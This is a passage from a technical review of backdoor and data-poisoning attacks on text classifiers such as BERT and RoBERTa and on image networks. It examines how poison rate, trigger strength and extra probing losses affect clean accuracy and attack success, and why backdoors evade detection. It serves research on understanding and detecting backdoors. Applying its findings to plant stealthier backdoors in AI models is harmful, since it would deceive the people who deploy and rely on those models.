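| AG's News | −0.83 | +0.37 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| All | −1.55 | +0.60 | −0.19 | −0.39 |

Raising the poison rate lowered clean accuracy in all 18 combinations. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.32 points with BERT, 2.91 with DistilBERT and 2.58 with RoBERTa.

At a 20% poison rate, all 1,384 poisoned SST-2 sentences come from the non-target class, which loses about 40% of its clean training examples. On AG's News, the same rate removes about 27% of the clean examples from each of the three non-target topics. AG's News is also much larger, which may be why clean accuracy fell less there.

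Putting the original sentences back recovered 0.77, 2.20 and 0.82 points for the three models with the syntactic trigger on SST-2. Over all 18 combinations, it recovered 0.60 of the 1.55 points lost. Accuracy rose even though the poisoned share of the data also rose, from a fifth to between a third and a half. If the poisoned examples caused most of the loss, accuracy should have fallen further. The comparison isn't perfect, because the larger training set also gave the network more training steps. At a 1% poison rate, where there is little to put back, keeping the originals raised accuracy by only 0.13 points on average.

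Some of the remaining loss may come from poisoned sentences with a weak trigger. If a paraphrase hardly changes the structure of a negative review, the result is an ordinary negative review labeled "positive". Training on it makes the network slightly worse at classifying sentiment, because the review has no clear trigger for the network to associate with the wrong label.

Further training on clean data raised the accuracy of the standard models by 1.73 points on average, slightly more than the higher poison rate had lowered it. The average attack success rate (ASR) was still 77%, so a network can have a fairly strong backdoor and normal accuracy. The tables don't include unpoisoned models, so they show only how much accuracy changes with more poison or another loss term, not how much a backdoor lowers it in total.

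### An extra loss that competes with the task

At a 1% poison rate, the probing loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.19 points on average; accuracy fell in 10 combinations and rose in 8. At 20%, the average drop was 0.39 points, and accuracy fell in 14 combinations. In the label-consistent attacks and after clean fine-tuning, the average drop was below 0.1 points. The largest drop in any setting was 1.32 points, for RoBERTa on SST-2 with the syntactic trigger at a 1% poison rate.

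Chen and colleagues attribute the small losses to the network learning *non-robust features*, such as the trigger itself. Another possible explanation is that recognising the trigger and classifying the text compete for limited room in the network. In that case, the smallest model should suffer most. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT, but the results don't show this pattern:

| Model | Probing loss, 1% | Probing loss, 20% | Poison rate raised from 1% to 20% |
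|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.12 | −0.38 | −1.92 |
| BERT | −0.19 | −0.31 | −1.48 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | −0.47 | −1.26 |

The weak competition here is unsurprising because the probing head can use a direction that the sentiment readout doesn't use, as in the two-coordinate example. A more demanding extra task can lower clean accuracy more, as the reconstruction loss in Trap and Replace did.

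### How much of this is noise

The SST-2 accuracies in the tables match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,821, the size of the standard test set. For example, 91.16% is 1,660 sentences. At 91% accuracy, one standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{1821}} \approx 0.67 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The largest drop, 1.32 points, is 24 sentences, or about two standard errors of a single score. When two models are tested on the same sentences, the standard error of the difference between their scores depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but if it were on 6% of sentences, the standard error would be about 0.57 points. Even then, 1.32 points wouldn't be very unusual as the largest of 18 differences.

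The averages are more informative. If the 18 differences were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect of the probing loss would run from −0.45 to +0.07 points at a 1% poison rate and from −0.63 to −0.14 at 20%. The true intervals are probably wider, because the combinations share test sets and pre-trained models. The probing loss therefore probably lowers clean accuracy slightly at 20%, but at 1% its effect can't be distinguished from zero. The effect of the poison rate is much clearer because it is larger and always has the same sign.

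A defender would find it very hard to notice a loss of 0.2 points. With the same 6% disagreement, they would need about 60,000 test inputs for the loss to be twice its standard error.

### Capacity

Poisoning experiments can't easily separate lost capacity from other causes of a drop in clean accuracy, because training changes the whole network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021, a different group from the one that introduced style triggers) studied a simpler case in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They took trained image classifiers and replaced one narrow path through the layers, usually a single channel wide, with a tiny network that responds to the trigger, without retraining the rest. Any drop in clean accuracy must then come from losing the old path or from the new one responding to clean images.

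The ASR was above 99% for every architecture, but the drop in clean accuracy varied greatly. On CIFAR-10, the median drop was 0.24 points for VGG-16, 0.64 for Wide-ResNet-40, 3.45 for ResNet-110 and 9.37 for MobileNet-V2. The drop for VGG-16 was smaller than the spread of 0.75 points among the ten clean VGG-16 networks. VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet-40 have many channels per layer, so one channel matters little, while MobileNet-V2 is a compact network with much less spare capacity. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes, the median drops were 1.28 points for VGG-16 and 13.56 for MobileNet-V2.

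Clean accuracy also varied among networks with the same architecture. In ten ResNet-110 networks, it ranged from 27.88% to 91.72% after the change, although the ASR was between 99.6% and 99.9% in all of them. The strength of a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how much clean accuracy is lost. In these networks, the drop depended on how much the main task relied on the lost path.

These figures probably overstate how much capacity ordinary poisoning takes up. A network that learns the backdoor and the main task together can move useful features elsewhere, but these networks could not adapt.

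### Clean inputs mistaken for triggered ones

The same study shows false positives unusually clearly. One of its triggers was an Instagram filter, and the tiny network could not reliably tell filtered photographs from ordinary ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues varied how strongly the tiny network's output counted towards the target class in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The table shows three of their eight settings, the original network and the result for a patch trigger.

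| Trigger and setting | ASR | Clean accuracy | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.08% | 73.36% | 91.52% |
| Patch | 99.91% | 72.63% | 91.22% |
| Filter, weak | 17.97% | 70.21% | 90.07% |
| Filter, medium | 67.82% | 67.68% | 89.93% |
| Filter, strong | 92.36% | 63.01% | 89.86% |

The three filter settings have the same missing path, so lost capacity can't explain the 7.2-point difference in clean accuracy between the weak and strong settings. Instead, the backdoor seems to have pushed the target class above the correct one on clean photographs that resembled filtered ones. As the last column shows, the correct class stayed among the network's five highest-scoring classes almost as often as before.

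With the easily recognised patch, the network had a higher attack success rate (ASR) and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. Such a trigger mostly avoids the trade-off that arises when a trigger is hard to recognise, where the network can miss fewer triggered inputs only by misclassifying more clean ones.

The probing loss might even help clean accuracy, because a clearer trigger signal should mean fewer false positives. In the standard attack on BERT with the syntactic trigger, a linear probe had an error rate of about 11%. If the classifier gave the target label to every clean sentence that this probe mistakes for a triggered one, and the probe's errors were spread evenly, clean accuracy on SST-2 would fall by about five points. At the 2% error rate that the probing loss produced, it would fall by about 0.9 points. The measured drops are much smaller than five points, so the classifier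 must separate clean from triggered sentences better than the first probe does, or rely on other evidence too. Still, the clearer signal may offset part of any harm the probing loss does to clean accuracy.

Measuring accuracy on each class could help distinguish false positives, where clean inputs activate the backdoor, from competition for features. In a two-class task, false positives lower accuracy only on the source class, since clean target-class inputs already get the target label. Competition for features would probably lower accuracy on both classes. Chen and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

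### Stronger triggers can do less damage

The idea that an obvious trigger interferes less with the main task also has a mathematical version. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse linear classifiers trained on a limited number of examples. The data are like those of the quadratic-neuron model, with mean $\mu$ for the positive class and $-\mu$ for the negative one. The attacker adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to negative examples that make up a fraction $\phi$ of the whole training set, and relabels them as positive. Here $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in training only, and the trigger used in testing has a separate, fixed strength.

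A classifier with weights $\theta$ outputs "positive" when $\theta^\top x > 0$. Its clean accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{\beta a^2 + \zeta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The *benign alignment* $a$ is the average value of $\mu^\top\theta$ and measures how strongly the weights respond to the real difference between the classes. The term $\beta a^2$ is the variance in the classifier's score that comes with this response, because clean inputs also vary along the directions it uses. If $\mu$ is one of the principal directions of the noise, $\beta$ is the variance in that direction divided by $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The noise floor $\zeta$ comes mainly from random errors in the weights. It grows with the number of input dimensions per training example and disappears with unlimited data. (Strictly, $\zeta$ also includes a small contribution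 from the trigger direction.)

Let $\beta = \zeta = 0.25$. If $a = 1$, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{0.5} = 1.41$ and accuracy is 92.1%. If $a = 2$, the fraction is $2/\sqrt{1.25} = 1.79$ and accuracy is 96.3%. A larger $a$ raises accuracy because the class signal grows while the noise floor stays the same. Without a noise floor, $a$ would cancel out and accuracy would be 97.7% in both cases.

A stronger training trigger raises $a$. At $\alpha = 0$ there is no trigger, and the poisoned examples are negative examples with the wrong label, so they pull the weights away from $\mu$. When $\alpha$ is large, the classifier can fit these examples by giving a small weight to the trigger direction, and they interfere much less with the main task.

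The ASR depends on $\alpha$ differently. It is approximately $\Phi\big((\alpha_{\text{test}}\,b - a)/\sigma\big)$, where $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ is the strength of the test trigger, $b$ is the average value of $v^\top\theta$, and $\sigma^2 = \beta a^2 + \zeta$. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, the two alignments are, to leading order,

$$a = \frac{m\big[(1-2\phi) + \phi(1-\phi)\,q\,\alpha^2\big]}{D}, \qquad b = \frac{\phi\, q\,\big[1+2(1-\phi)m\big]\,\alpha}{D},$$

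$$D = 1 + m + \phi\, q\,\big[1+(1-\phi)m\big]\,\alpha^2.$$

The number $m$ is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart, and $q$ is larger when the data vary less in the trigger direction. With $m = q = 1$ and $\phi = 5\%$, the formulas give:

| Training trigger strength $\alpha$ | Benign alignment $a$ | Trigger alignment $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.069 |
| 4.5 | 0.469 | 0.164 |
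| 20 | 0.485 | 0.071 |

With no poison, $a$ would be 0.5. The trigger alignment peaks near $\alpha = 4.5$ and then falls roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, because a very strong trigger needs only a small weight to be effective in training. If the test trigger is much weaker than the training trigger, that weight may be too small to change the label. So as the training trigger gets stronger, clean accuracy keeps rising, while the ASR rises and then falls.

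Wu and colleagues found something similar in image networks when they varied the strength of two triggers separately in training and testing. Weak test triggers were less likely to activate the backdoor, but networks that did learn the backdoor from a weak training trigger responded to a wider range of trigger strengths.

For CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 input dimensions and about 9,600 training images, Flynn and colleagues calculate that the noise floor makes up about 20% of the variance in a logistic regression's score. (They give the poison rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another.) Under the squared-loss formula, $a$ is 10% below its clean value when the trigger is invisible and $\phi = 5\%$. With a 20% noise floor, that reduction would lower a classifier's accuracy from 84% by only about half a percentage point.

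The formulas also suggest why the poison rate matters more when the trigger is subtle. With $m = 1$ and $\phi = 20\%$, $a$ falls by 40% if the trigger is invisible but by only 11% if it is very strong. Syntactic and style triggers are hard to recognise, and raising their poison rate to 20% lowered the clean accuracy of Chen and colleagues' models by 1.55 points on average. In Zhang and colleagues' image network, a patch at a 50% poison rate reduced clean accuracy by about half a point. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to be more than suggestive.

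### Where the theory is proved

Flynn and colleagues prove that, for squared loss, $a$ rises with trigger strength and $b$ peaks. They assume that the data are Gaussian, that the trigger direction is unrelated to the class difference, and that the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples.

For other convex losses, such as the logistic loss, they prove that $b$ peaks when data is limited in the same way. Their results about $a$ assume unlimited data. As $\alpha$ grows, the classifier approaches the one that training without the poisoned examples would produce. A strong trigger therefore removes the harm from the wrong labels, but not the harm from replacing clean examples. They also show that one training step from that limiting classifier lowers $a$ at any trigger strength, but this doesn't prove that $a$ rises steadily as $\alpha$ grows.

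The theory has a gap here, because the noise floor that links $a$ to accuracy disappears with unlimited data. The evidence that clean accuracy rises for logistic regression on limited data therefore comes from numerical solutions and experiments. The experiments used two CIFAR-10 classes, a 2×2-pixel patch and a 5% poison rate, with 25 runs per setting. Clean accuracy rose and the ASR peaked both in logistic regression and in a ResNet-18, a deep network that the theory doesn't cover. Flynn and colleagues did not test text triggers or more than two classes.

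In the quadratic-neuron model, poisoning leaves balanced clean accuracy unchanged to first order. The result doesn't contradict this, because the model assumes unlimited data and so has no noise floor.

### Harm to a single class

Average clean accuracy can stay almost the same while accuracy on one class falls. In the quadratic-neuron model, for example, source-class accuracy falls and target-class accuracy rises by the same amount. Replacing clean examples with poisoned ones can have a similar effect. At a 20% poison rate on SST-2, about 3,460 clean positive sentences remain but only about 2,080 clean negative ones. Suppose the classifier's scores for both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, and its accuracy on each class is 91% when the data are balanced. If it adjusts its threshold to the remaining clean examples, accuracy falls to 87.5% on negative sentences and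 rises to 93.7% on positive ones.

Overall accuracy would then be 90.6%, a drop of 0.4 points that is well within sampling error. Accuracy on negative sentences would fall by 3.5 points, which is more than three standard errors, so a test that reported each class separately could detect the drop.

In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a backdoor may have reduced accuracy on a whole class. They ran a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 and measured the network's accuracy on a small set of clean images kept for repairing it. Accuracy was 99% at a 5% poison rate but 92% at 10%. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the training data, so a 10% poison rate puts the trigger on every training image of the target class. Because the network never trains on that class without the trigger, it may have learned to rely on the trigger to recognise it. Misclassifying about 70% of the clean target-class images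 would be enough to explain the seven-point drop. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, but their software includes a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network assigns each label to images of each class.

Damage to one class is easy to miss when there are many classes, as in the vision transformers with edited weights. Averaging over different tests can also hide changes, as with the TruthfulQA scores in ToxScreen.

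### Inputs that resemble the trigger

A standard test set also contains very few inputs that resemble the trigger, so clean accuracy is a poor measure of how the network classifies them. In Dai and Chen's film-review classifier, the trigger was "I watched this 3D movie". A genuine negative review might say "I saw this film in 3D", and the network might label it positive. If one review in a thousand contains such a sentence and the network gets all of them wrong, clean accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

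Wu and colleagues found that an altered trigger can activate a backdoor. They trained networks with a patch in one position and tested them with the patch in another. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor trained with the top left corner, but patches in the bottom corners could not. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, so it isn't a general rule about which altered triggers work. Altered triggers generally worked better at higher poison rates.

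These were still artificial patches, and the experiments don't show how often natural images set off a backdoor by accident. Researchers who know the trigger could measure this by collecting ordinary inputs that resemble it and comparing the backdoored model's errors on them with a clean model's. If the backdoored model made no errors on 300 such inputs, its true error rate on similar inputs would probably be below about 1%.
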